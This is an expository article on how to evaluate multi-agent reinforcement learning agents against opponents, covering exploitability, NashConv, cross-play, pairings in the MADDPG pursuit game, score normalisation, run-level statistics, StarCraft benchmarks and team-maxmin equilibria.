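# Evaluating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Opponents: One Against One and One Against Many

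## Games, scores and opponents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Researchers have used it to train programs for Go, poker, StarCraft II and Diplomacy, and for practical work such as directing robots in a warehouse. The agents may be rivals, partners or a mixture of both. When an agent has rivals, its score depends on which rivals it faces, so the score alone is not enough to judge how good the agent is.

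The usual mathematical model is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build it from a set of agents, a set of states (a state is the whole situation at one moment), a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of every possible next state, given the current state and the agents' combined actions. At each step, every agent picks an action, the game moves to the next state, and each agent collects its own reward, until the game ends. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and actions, not on how the game got there. Agents often cannot see the whole state (a poker player sees only one hand and the table), so a fuller version of the model adds observations, which specify what each agent sees, given the state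 and the actions that led to it.

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The agent's return is the sum of the rewards it collects in an episode, which is one complete play of the game. Many authors discount the rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives after *t* steps by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

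Games differ in how the agents' rewards relate. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) call a game cooperative when all agents share one reward, and competitive, or zero-sum, when their rewards sum to zero, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. Mixed-motive games lie between the two, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the classic example. In one common version, two players who both cooperate lose 1 point each, and two who both defect lose 3 each. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 5. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

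### Why a score belongs to a set of policies

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the expected return of agent *i* in a game of *n* players as

$$J_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_{1,t},\dots,a_{n,t})\right]$$

Here π stands for a policy, *s* for the state, *a* for an action and *r* for a reward. The expectation averages over the luck in the game and any random choices the policies make. The left-hand side matters for evaluation because it includes every player's policy, and none can be left out. To get a number for agent *i* alone, an evaluator has to hold the other policies fixed, which amounts to choosing an opponent.

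Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, shows how much the choice matters. Players in this game hold hidden digits and bid on how often a digit occurs across all hands. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, ran Solly one against one in a reduced version of the game. It won 60% of hands against OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, 55% against the same company's o3, 48% against elite human players, and 44% against a program that the team had trained for the sole purpose of beating it. So one unchanging policy is a comfortable winner or a clear loser, depending on who sits opposite. (The human figure rests on only 100 hands, which leaves a standard error of about five percentage points; the other three rest on 1,000 each.)

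In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so, as Unity's *Training intelligent adversaries using self-play with ML-Agents* points out, the opponent improves along with the learner. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a policy that plays an exact copy of itself averages zero reward, whatever its skill. The reward curve can therefore stay flat throughout training while the agent gets much better. For this reason, another page of Unity's documentation, *ELO Rating System*, warns that reward may be a poor guide to progress in adversarial games and recommends a rating instead.

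A rising curve is no more reliable as evidence of progress. Suppose an agent starts by always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, and each round of training finds whatever beats the previous version. The agent moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Every new version wins every game against its predecessor, yet after three rounds the agent plays exactly as it did at the start. Results that run in a circle like this are called non-transitive, and an agent can't rule them out by beating its own recent versions, however often it does so.

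### Four set-ups

The meaning of a score also depends on how the players are matched. One against one is the simplest arrangement. Each player has a return, and there is no team to score. In a zero-sum game, either player's return determines the other's. The main pitfall is ignoring which seat each player takes. When moving first is an advantage, the evaluator has to play the agent in both seats and average the results.

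A lone player may instead face a coordinated team. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022) describes the zero-sum form, in which every teammate receives the same payoff and the adversary receives minus the total. If three teammates get 1 point each, the lone player gets −3. The team's score is 3 if their payoffs are summed and 1 if they are averaged, and only the sum is the negative of the lone player's return. If a paper reports "team reward" without specifying which it used, readers can misread the result by a factor of three. Because teammates all receive the same payoff, an individual score doesn't measure that teammate's contribution. Teammates can also change their policies together, which gives the team options that no member has alone.

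When one agent plays among many independent players, each player has its own return. The sum of the others' returns is not worth reporting as a team score, because none of them is trying to raise it. The natural baseline for the agent's own score is an equal share, which is one seventh in seven-player Diplomacy. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) therefore counts any score above 14.3% as winning.

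The equal share is harder to find in three-player Liar's Poker, where a successful bidder collects one unit from each of the other two players and a failed bidder pays one unit to each. Two of the three players win when a bid fails, so the average win rate across the table can lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. This makes 33% the wrong baseline for Solly's 54% win rate against two elite humans. The money is easier to interpret because it sums to zero. Solly gained 0.17 units a hand with a standard error of 0.15, which Dewey and colleagues could not distinguish from breaking even.

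In the last arrangement, the hostile player is a member of the team. The team score should then count only the loyal members' rewards, or measure a shared outcome such as whether the team finished its task. If the saboteur's reward is the negative of the others' combined reward, including it makes every total zero. The saboteur's return measures damage only when compared with a control in which the same team plays with a loyal policy in the saboteur's place. Without that control, a weak team's poor results can be mistaken for the effect of sabotage.

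### Where test opponents come from

The simplest opponents are fixed scripts, such as a player that acts at random or one that follows a few hand-written rules. They behave the same way in every laboratory, so results are easy to compare. But an agent can score well by exploiting a single flaw in the script, so a high score doesn't show how it would fare against other opponents.

Evaluators can also take opponents from other training runs, where a run is one complete training of a policy from one random seed. Testing policies from separate runs or algorithms with or against each other is called cross-play. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of players on a simple laser-tag game several times, changing only the seed. They then matched player 1 from one run with player 2 from another and averaged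 the two players' combined return over 100 episodes. On one small map, the original pairs scored 30.44 and the mixed pairs 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the map with the worst result, the combined return fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 71.7%.

These players had trained under identical conditions, and much of what they had learned was how to deal with one particular partner. The losses were 0.3% in apple gathering and 2.2% in path finding, two other games in the same study, presumably because the players there hardly needed to react to each other. The measure adds both players' returns together, and players in laser tag score a point for each tag, so the fall means fewer tags overall but does not show which player got worse.

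The most demanding opponents are trained specifically against the agent under test. The trained opponent is called the attacker, and the fixed policy it trains against is called the victim. Developers also use this idea during training. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, had "main exploiter" agents that, according to Albrecht and colleagues, were meant to find weaknesses in the main agents while the main agents kept learning. In a test, the victim's policy doesn't change, which makes the attacker's task much easier.

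### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Game theory has a name for what an attacker is looking for. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given, fixed set of other policies. Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work one out by hand. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

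In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who always chooses rock is paper, which wins every game. If a player chooses each move at random with equal probability, every reply wins, draws and loses equally often and averages zero, so no opponent can exploit uniform play.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium play guarantees a player at least a fixed average payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the value of the game minus the policy's average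 payoff against an opponent's best response. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, and uniform play has an exploitability of 0. Always playing rock earns −1 against paper, so its exploitability is 1. Playing rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each earns an average of −0.25 against constant paper, so its exploitability is 0.25.

A player with low exploitability can still win little. In rock-paper-scissors, uniform random play can't be exploited, but it earns nothing on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock. When Lanctot and colleagues compared algorithms on Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, their own methods earned more against fixed bots, but a rival method, neural fictitious self-play, ended up less exploitable. Exploitability can also fail to separate strong players from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with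 a single losing line is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns.

Even so, ordinary matches can miss a large weakness. In the same paper, a Leduc poker agent trained with a standard learning algorithm lost 0.72 chips a game to a near-equilibrium player. An opponent playing the best response to the agent would have won 2.39 chips a game, averaged over the two seats, slightly more than a best response would win against a player who acts at random.

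To score a whole set of policies at once, researchers use NashConv, the sum of every player's gain from deviating alone. In the notation of Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, a software library of games and algorithms, it is

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi)=\sum_i \left[u_i(\text{BR}_i,\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\right]$$

where *u* is expected return, BR is a best response and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except player *i*. If both players always choose rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, and NashConv is 2. Many papers divide by the number of players and call the result exploitability. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a study that tried to reproduce earlier results, notes that the original works may use either figure, so a number without its definition can be wrong by a factor of two.

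With three or more players, more definitions are in use. Li and colleagues average the players' gains from deviating, whereas *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) extends a definition that uses the largest gain. These measures can differ even with two players. If one player always plays rock and the other plays uniformly at random, only the second can gain by deviating, so the sum of the gains is 1, the average is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.

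The guarantee also weakens in a three-player game, where a player who follows an equilibrium policy can still do badly if the other two do not follow theirs. Outside zero-sum games, NashConv measures how stable the players' policies are, not how well the players do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection has a NashConv of 0, since a player who alone switched to cooperation would lose 2 more points. Mutual cooperation has a NashConv of 2, even though it leaves both players better off.

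Computing an exact best response requires searching the entire tree of possible play, which is infeasible in large games. Researchers can instead train an attacker to approximate one. When the victim's policy is fixed, it becomes part of the environment, so the attacker can be trained with standard single-agent reinforcement learning. No policy earns more on average than the best response, so the attacker's expected winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent would win. A successful attack proves that the victim has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the attacker learned badly.

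In three-player tests of Solly, Dewey and colleagues trained an attacker against two fixed copies of Solly, separately for each seat, and it earned about 0.25 units a round. A network with layers four times as large did no better. That makes it less likely that the attacker was too small, but a different kind of attacker might still earn more.

The gap can be measured in games where the exact answer is available. Timbers and colleagues recovered 4.46 of a true NashConv of 4.78 for their weak Leduc agent. They also attacked three deliberately bad strategies in a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em. Against a player who always folds, their learned attacker and an older method with built-in poker knowledge both found practically all of the possible 1.50. Against a player who always calls, the learned attacker found 1.61 of a possible 2.33, while the older method found 2.31. Against a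 player who acts at random, the learned attacker found 8.71 of a possible 8.80, while the older method found 5.69. Taking the better result for each strategy would have brought all three estimates to within about 1% of the true value.

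## Three pursuers against one prey

Training a new attacker against every policy takes a lot of computation, so many studies settle for a test that needs less. They train two algorithms in each role of a game and play all four combinations. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the algorithm MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), used this test. In one of its games, a team of three slower predators chases one faster prey around an arena with obstacles, and each touch rewards the predators and penalizes the prey. Both the algorithm and the games are still in use. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) uses MADDPG as its baseline on a version of this pursuit game.

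MADDPG builds on an older algorithm, DDPG, which trains two neural networks for each agent. The actor is the policy: it turns the agent's observation into an action. The critic estimates the return that the action will bring, and the actor adjusts its weights in whatever direction raises that estimate. When several agents each run DDPG separately, an agent's critic takes in only that agent's own observation and action. Everyone else is part of the environment, which therefore keeps changing as the others learn. MADDPG gives every agent's critic the observations and actions of all *N* agents during training. The update for agent *i*'s actor is

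$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(o_1,\dots,o_N,a_1,\dots,a_N)\right]$$

where μ is the actor, θ its weights, *o* an observation and *Q* the critic's estimate, taken at the action the actor would choose. Separate DDPG agents would have *Q*(*o*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) instead. Once the critic has everyone's actions, it no longer matters to the prediction which policies chose them, so the learning problem holds still while the other agents change. Each agent has its own critic, which allows opposed rewards. The actors never get the extra information, and nobody needs the critics after training, so in a test MADDPG and DDPG policies work from the same inputs.

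### The four pairings

Lowe and colleagues trained the policies until they converged, using three random seeds, then averaged the results over 1,000 further iterations (in effect, test episodes). The prey was 30% faster than the predators in one game and 100% faster in another. The table gives the average number of touches per episode, so higher numbers are better for the predators and worse for the prey.

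| Game | Predators | Touches on MADDPG prey | Touches on DDPG prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prey 30% faster | MADDPG | 11.0 | 16.1 |
| Prey 30% faster | DDPG | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| Prey 100% faster | MADDPG | 0.202 | 0.405 |
| Prey 100% faster | DDPG | 0.298 | 0.321 |

In their summary, Lowe and colleagues compare the two mixed pairings of the first game. MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times an episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. Because both the predators and the prey use different algorithms in the two pairings, the gap of 5.8 is not a clean measure of how much better MADDPG is.

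DDPG predators chasing MADDPG prey make 10.3 touches, while MADDPG predators chasing DDPG prey make 16.1, a gap of 5.8. How much of that gap is attributed to each side depends on which side is switched first. Switching the predators first adds only 0.7 touches and switching the prey then adds 5.1, so the prey accounts for nearly the whole gap. Switching the prey first lowers the count by 0.9, to 9.4, and switching the predators then adds 6.7, so the predators account for more than the whole gap. Neither order is more correct. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing one side depends on who is on the other side. Here, switching to MADDPG predators adds 6.7 touches against DDPG prey but only 0.7 against MADDPG prey, and that difference of 6.0 is larger than the gap itself.

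In the first game, which prey is harder to catch depends on the predators. MADDPG predators touch the MADDPG prey less often than the DDPG prey (11.0 touches against 16.1), but DDPG predators touch the DDPG prey slightly less often (9.4 against 10.3). In the second game, the MADDPG prey is harder to catch for both kinds of predator, but, unlike in the first game, which predators do better depends on the prey. MADDPG predators catch the DDPG prey more often than DDPG predators do (0.405 against 0.321) and the MADDPG prey less often (0.202 against 0.298).

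The reversal in the first game is 0.9 touches, which could be chance given three training runs and no published spread. The interaction of 6.0 is harder to attribute to chance. Lowe and colleagues also do not say whether the mixed pairs trained together or met only after separate training. If they trained together, the table shows how two algorithms perform while adapting to each other, which is weaker evidence of how a finished policy would perform against an unfamiliar opponent. In either case, no predator team trained solely to catch one prey with a fixed policy, as the attackers in the robot contests described later do, so such a team could touch the DDPG prey more than 16.1 times.

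In games with interchangeable seats, evaluators can have two programs swap sides, and in the card game Dou Dizhu they can also replay identical deals. Predators and prey have different tasks, so swapping algorithms only produces the other mixed pairing. Evaluators also have to run the two pairings in which both sides use the same algorithm to detect any interaction between the predators' algorithm and the prey's.

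Testing predators only against prey trained with the same algorithm is even worse. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, trained several algorithms on this kind of game, each in both roles at once. Predators trained with MAPPO, a later algorithm that also uses centralised critics, scored far above MADDPG's predators, and Lee and colleagues conclude that they had learned to cooperate. They may well have, but they were chasing MAPPO's prey, so weak prey could also explain their scores. The highest prey scores went to DQN, which trained each agent separately and whose predators, according to the paper, had not learned to hunt together. Those scores could therefore come from good prey or from poor predators.

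A full table of pairings can also give a consistent result. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) compared their algorithm, LEICA, with MAPPO on a pursuit game. Switching the predators from MAPPO to LEICA raised their return by 5.9 against MAPPO prey and by 6.0 against LEICA prey. Switching the prey to LEICA raised its return by 8.7 against MAPPO predators and by 11.9 against LEICA predators. LEICA did better than MAPPO in both roles against either opponent, which a single match between the two algorithms could not have shown. However, the table has no confidence intervals, which are needed for gains this small (the predators' returns are around 160).

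Lowe and colleagues also tried to make policies less dependent on one opponent. They trained two sub-policies for each side and picked one at random at the start of every episode, so neither side could specialize against a single opposing policy. They tested these ensembles in a game with four predators and one obstacle. Single-policy predators touched single-policy prey 0.201 times an episode and ensemble prey 0.125 times. Ensemble predators touched them 0.211 and 0.170 times, respectively. The ensemble did better in both roles against both opponents, although ensemble predators had only a tiny advantage over single-policy predators when chasing single-policy prey.

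### When both sides can succeed

A single count of touches measures how well both predators and prey do, but other games need two numbers. In physical deception, two cooperating agents and one adversary move around two landmarks, and only the cooperating agents know which landmark is the target. According to Farama Foundation's *Simple Adversary*, the documentation of the game's current version, the team earns more the closer its nearest member is to the target, and less the closer the adversary is. The adversary earns more the closer it gets to the target. The team therefore does well to cover both landmarks and avoid revealing which one is the target.

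Lowe and colleagues used ten seeds for this game and counted a side as successful if it got within a small distance of the target.

| Team | Adversary | Team success | Adversary success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% | 55.2 |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% | 75.8 |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% | 9.9 |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% | 36.1 |

MADDPG does better in both roles against either opponent. Both sides can reach the target in the same episode, so the two success rates add up to more than 100% in every row, and neither can be calculated from the other. Lowe and colleagues describe the 94.4% as the share of episodes in which the team deceived the adversary, but that adversary reached the target in 39.2% of episodes.

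The difference between the two sides' success rates is a useful summary, but it can mislead on its own. In a larger version with four cooperating agents and four landmarks, the MADDPG team succeeded 81.5% of the time against a MADDPG adversary, which succeeded 28.3% of the time, a difference of 53.2 points. Against a DDPG adversary, the rates were 69.6% and 19.8%, a difference of 49.8 points. The smaller difference makes the DDPG adversary look like the stronger opponent, even though it reached the target less often than the MADDPG adversary did. The difference shrank because the team's success rate fell by more than the adversary's.

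With two landmarks, an adversary that picked one at random and always reached it would succeed half the time. The MADDPG adversary reached the target in 59.0% of episodes against the DDPG pair, which suggests that the pair's movements revealed the target. The DDPG adversary reached it in only 16.4% of episodes against the MADDPG pair. This is far below the rate for guessing, and may be due as much to the adversary's poor movement as to the pair's deception.

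### One catch, two team scores

Many papers report rewards where Lowe and colleagues reported touches, so the team's score depends on how the game rewards each member. For simple_tag, the current library version of the pursuit game, Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag* lists three predators, one prey and two obstacles as the default, with +10 for the predators and −10 for the prey at each collision. This leaves unclear whether the +10 goes to the predator that made the catch or to all three. Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag*, from the library's previous home, shows that every predator receives 10 points whenever any of them touches the prey, while the prey loses 10 for each predator touching it.

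If one predator touches the prey for a single step, all three predators receive 10 each and the prey loses 10. The predators' scores sum to 30 and average 10. The two sides' scores therefore add up to 0 if the predators' scores are averaged, but to 20 if they are summed, so the game is not zero-sum under the sum. If two predators touch the prey at once, all three receive 20 each, for a sum of 60 and a mean of 20, and the prey loses 20.

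Multiplying one side's payoff by three doesn't change which policy is best for it, so no player has a reason to play differently, but it does change the reported numbers. If a predator team could get one more touch per episode by switching policy, that gain is 10 points before the multiplication and 30 after. NashConv adds up such gains, so it changes too.

Even the mean version stops being zero-sum when the prey nears the edge of the arena, because the prey then loses points that no predator gains. The penalty along one axis is 0.5 points a step at a distance of 0.95 from the centre, for example, and rises to as much as 10 farther out. A prey can therefore raise its return just by staying in bounds, without becoming any harder to catch. Farama Foundation's *MPE*, the overview of the whole family of games, states that agents in its adversarial tasks are opposed, but "not always in a perfectly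 zero-sum manner".

The table in the LEICA comparison lists a return of 162.7 for MAPPO predators against MAPPO prey, but a reader cannot tell whether that is one predator's return or the team's total. If the game kept the library's default rewards, 162.7 means about 16 touches an episode in the first case and about 5 in the second.

Lowe and colleagues call the prey the "adversary" and the predators the "agents", but the library reverses these names. Its predators are adversary_0, adversary_1 and adversary_2, and its prey is agent_0. Copying an "adversary score" from one source to the other therefore swaps the two sides.

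The game also varies. By default, the library makes the prey 30% faster than the predators, as in Lowe and colleagues' first game, but it has two obstacles instead of their three, and discrete moves instead of the continuous ones in the original code. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), a simple script controls the prey, which makes the task purely cooperative.

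### Scores between 0 and 1

Lowe and colleagues plot their main comparison on a scale from 0 to 1, which puts games with different units on one chart. The usual formula is

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{x-x_{\text{low}}}{x_{\text{high}}-x_{\text{low}}}$$

and the result depends on which policies supply the low and high ends. Take the 10.3 touches that DDPG predators made on MADDPG prey. If the ends are the lowest and highest counts in the same game, 9.4 and 16.1, the 10.3 becomes 0.13. Drop the pairing that scored 16.1, so that 11.0 is the highest, and it becomes 0.56. Put the 16.1 back and add a team of predators that never catches anything, and it becomes 0.64. The predators and the prey have not changed at all.

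On this scale, bars of equal height can also represent very different numbers of touches. The distance from 0 to 1 is 6.7 touches per episode in the game with the slightly faster prey, but only 0.2, or one touch every five episodes, in the game with the much faster prey.

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) recommends taking both ends of the scale from the algorithms under comparison. That works within one study, but any algorithm that later sets a new high or low changes the other algorithms' scores. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same named reference policies, with the same returns, against the same opponents. Publishing the raw values, as Lowe and colleagues did in their appendix, lets readers redo the scaling.

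### A thousand episodes from three training runs

An average over 1,000 episodes sounds precise, and for the particular policies in the test it is. A claim about an algorithm is different, because another training run would have produced another policy. Episodes played by the same trained policy share all its habits, good and bad. With *R* training runs and *E* test episodes for each, the standard error of the overall mean is

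$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{R\,E}}$$

where σ_run is the spread of true averages between runs and σ_episode the spread between episodes of one run. More episodes shrink only the second term.

In a hypothetical example, the standard deviation is 2 touches between runs and 5 touches between episodes within a run. Treating 1,000 episodes from three runs as 1,000 independent results gives a standard error of 0.17 and a 95% interval of about ±0.3 touches. The correct standard error is 1.17, and the 95% interval is about ±5 touches because there are only three runs from which to estimate that error. Spreading the same 1,000 episodes over ten runs would narrow the interval to about ±1.5 touches.

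Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published between 2016 and 2022, and found that a third reported no measure of uncertainty at all. They propose a standard protocol:

- Train each algorithm ten times from scratch.
- Test it on 32 episodes after every 10,000 training steps, and report the mean with a 95% confidence interval.
- For the final score, take the best policy found in training and test it on 320 new episodes.
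- To combine several tasks, use the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and so ignores freak runs at either end.
- Compute the interval around that mean with a stratified bootstrap, which means redrawing the runs at random within each task, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result many times.

They also want environment designers to fix the set of tasks in advance, and they show why by reanalysing published data on 14 StarCraft battle maps. With all 14 maps, they confirmed that the algorithm QMIX outperformed a rival called VDN. They then kept only six maps, a typical number for a paper, with two easy, two medium and two hard. The difference in performance vanished, and VDN seemed to learn faster.

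The protocol covers only cooperative games, where a team has a single return to track. In a contest, both sides come from training runs. If ten predator teams each play the same ten prey, there are 100 pairings but only ten runs on each side, and one unusually weak prey affects ten of the pairings. A bootstrap over these pairings should resample the predator runs and the prey runs separately.

Kim and colleagues follow the same principle in their main experiments, where teams fight scripted opponents. They count each training run as one result, however many episodes it played, and their bootstrap resamples the tasks first and then the runs. With eight runs on each of five medium-sized tasks, LEICA led QMIX by 17.85 percentage points against familiar opponents, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to 36.64. The interval is wide partly because it includes uncertainty about how the result would carry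 over to other tasks. The lead was clearly significant in a separate test that held the five tasks fixed.

### Algorithm against algorithm in StarCraft

Those 14 maps come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle and the game's built-in script controls the enemy. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best reported win rates on most popular maps were at or near 100%. Such wins may not carry over to other opponents. In a similar battle game, Kim and colleagues trained MAPPO and QMIX teams on a range of scripted enemy strategies and starting positions. The teams won about 60% of battles in the set-ups they had trained on and roughly 20% in new ones.

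*StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the scripted opponent with other learning algorithms. In the paired mode of its benchmark, SC2BA (StarCraft II battle arena), one algorithm controls each army and both keep learning. Each of eight algorithms played all eight, including itself, in seven battles with equal armies and mirrored starting positions. Each pairing had five training runs of 10 million steps, with 32 test episodes at each checkpoint. An algorithm's score is its median win rate, averaged over all eight opponents.

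No algorithm did best in all seven battles. For most of training, DOP led in four and QMIX in two. Scores also rose and fell as the opponents adapted, so a win rate in this mode applies only to those two learners at that point in their training.

COMA was the weakest of the eight algorithms when the armies were equal. But when Li, Zhang and colleagues gave it six marines and its opponents five, nearly all of the other algorithms, including DOP, failed to beat it. The extra marine usually mattered more than the choice of algorithm, so a ranking from this benchmark means little unless the army sizes are reported with it.

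In a second mode, the learning team meets one of nine frozen opponents, chosen at random for each episode. The nine are one trained model from each of the eight algorithms, plus the built-in script. Averaged over ten battles, DOP reached a win rate of about 80%, but no algorithm got above 50% with five marines against six. The learning teams train and are tested against the same nine opponents, so these figures show how well an algorithm learns to beat a known and varied group, but not how well it would do against an opponent it hasn't trained against.

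Li, Zhang and colleagues came closer to answering that question by playing teams from both modes against teams that had trained only against the script. The teams that had trained against other algorithms won more often, and those from the paired mode did slightly better than those from the mixed mode. The script-trained teams may have been easy to beat, since they had never faced an opponent that learned.

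An earlier study with more runs points to the same conclusion. In *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game*, Leroy, Pisane and Ernst (2022) trained StarCraft teams with three algorithms, ten times for each training method. Teams trained in a population of five learning teams generally did best against varied opponents, and teams trained against a single script did worst, even on a map where the script beat every trained team. On the other map, adding the script to the pool of test opponents raised the ratings of the teams that had trained against it, although their policies had not changed.

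## A small matrix game of two teammates against one opponent

Nobody knows how much a perfect opposing team would have gained in the pursuit and StarCraft experiments, but we can work this out by hand for a game with only eight outcomes. Two teammates and a lone player each pick 0 or 1 without seeing the others' choices. The team scores 1 if the teammates match each other and the lone player picks the other bit, and 0 otherwise. This score is counted once for the whole team, and the lone player's return is its negative.

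| Teammates pick | Lone player picks 0 | Lone player picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Different bits | 0 | 0 |

### What the team can guarantee

Suppose one teammate picks 0 with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, each using its own source of randomness. If the lone player picks 1, the team scores when both teammates pick 0, which has probability *pq*. If the lone player picks 0, the team scores with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The team can count on only the smaller of these two numbers. Their product is

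$$pq(1-p)(1-q)=p(1-p)\cdot q(1-q)\le\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16}$$

because *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 1/4. Two numbers whose product is at most 1/16 can't both be above 1/4, so no pair of independent strategies guarantees the team more than 1/4. Two fair coins guarantee exactly that.

If the teammates secretly flip one coin and both play the result, they always match. The lone player picks the wrong bit half the time whatever it does, so the team is guaranteed an average score of 1/2. The team can't guarantee more, because a lone player who flips its own fair coin will match any bit the teammates agree on half the time. The teammates' coin has to stay secret, because a lone player who sees it can copy it and hold the team to 0.

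Farina's lecture notes *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (2021) use this game, with the lone player's bit relabelled, to show that the order of commitment matters. If independent teammates have to fix their strategies first, they can secure only 1/4. If the lone player has to go first, its best strategy is to flip a fair coin, and the team then gets 1/2 by playing (0,0). In a two-player zero-sum game both numbers would equal the value of the game. Here they differ, so anyone who computes exploitability by subtracting "the value" has to specify which one. The natural choice for judging the lone player is 1/2, the least it can concede to a team that is free to respond.

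### Changing one policy or both

Let all three players flip fair coins, so that the team scores 1/4. Then let the teammates change their probabilities of picking 0 to 1/2 + *a* and 1/2 + *b*, while the lone player keeps flipping its coin. The team's expected score becomes

$$\tfrac14+ab$$

If only one teammate changes, *a* or *b* is zero and the score stays at 1/4. The lone player can't gain by switching, because the team scores 1/4 against either bit. No player gains by deviating alone, so NashConv is 0. But if both teammates move to 0, *a* and *b* are both 1/2 and the score doubles to 1/2.

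An evaluator who retrains one opponent at a time would therefore find no gain and call the lone player unexploitable. The evaluator would expect the lone player to lose 1/4 of a point per game, but a pair retrained together would take 1/2. Calling the lone player unexploitable is still right in one sense, because no other policy would concede less than 1/2 to such a pair.

The same test can also pass a bad policy. Suppose all three players always pick 0. The team scores nothing, and if one teammate switches alone, their choices no longer match, so the score stays at 0. The lone player already concedes nothing, so it can't improve either. NashConv is 0 again, even though the teammates would win every game if they both switched to 1.

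| Lone player | Teammates at the start | Team score at the start | Best score after one teammate changes | Best score after both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | Fair coins | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Always 0 | Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0 | Fair coins | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The lone player plays the same way in the last two rows, but the single-teammate test gives a gain of 0 in one and 1/4 in the other, because the result depends on what the unchanged teammate is doing. Retraining the teammates in turn, and keeping each change, solves the problem in the last row, because once one teammate has moved to 1, the other gains by following. In the other two rows, the first teammate to be retrained has no reason to move, so the search can stall unless random exploration pushes both teammates the same way.

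### What the teammates are allowed to share

von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the standard solution for a team whose members randomise separately. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the teammates use the independent strategies with the highest guaranteed score, and the opponent's reply is one that leaves no player wanting to switch alone. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team–maxmin equilibrium*, describe it as the best Nash equilibrium for the team, and unique except in degenerate cases. In the bit game, all three players flip fair coins. Any reply by the lone player concedes 1/4 to two fair coins, but only a fair coin completes the equilibrium, because a lean towards either bit would give each teammate a reason to favour the other one.

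The correlated version treats the team as one player whose actions are pairs of bits. Farina imagines the teammates writing several joint plans, sealing each in an envelope, secretly drawing one before play, and then following it without communicating further. If they can also talk privately during play, they become a single player in every respect.

| Solution | Before play | During play | Guarantee in the bit game |
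|---|---|---|---|
| Team-maxmin | Agree on strategies, but share no random draw | No messages | 1/4 |
| Correlated team-maxmin | Agree on strategies and share a secret random draw | No private messages | 1/2 |
| Team as a single player | Anything | Private messages | 1/2 |

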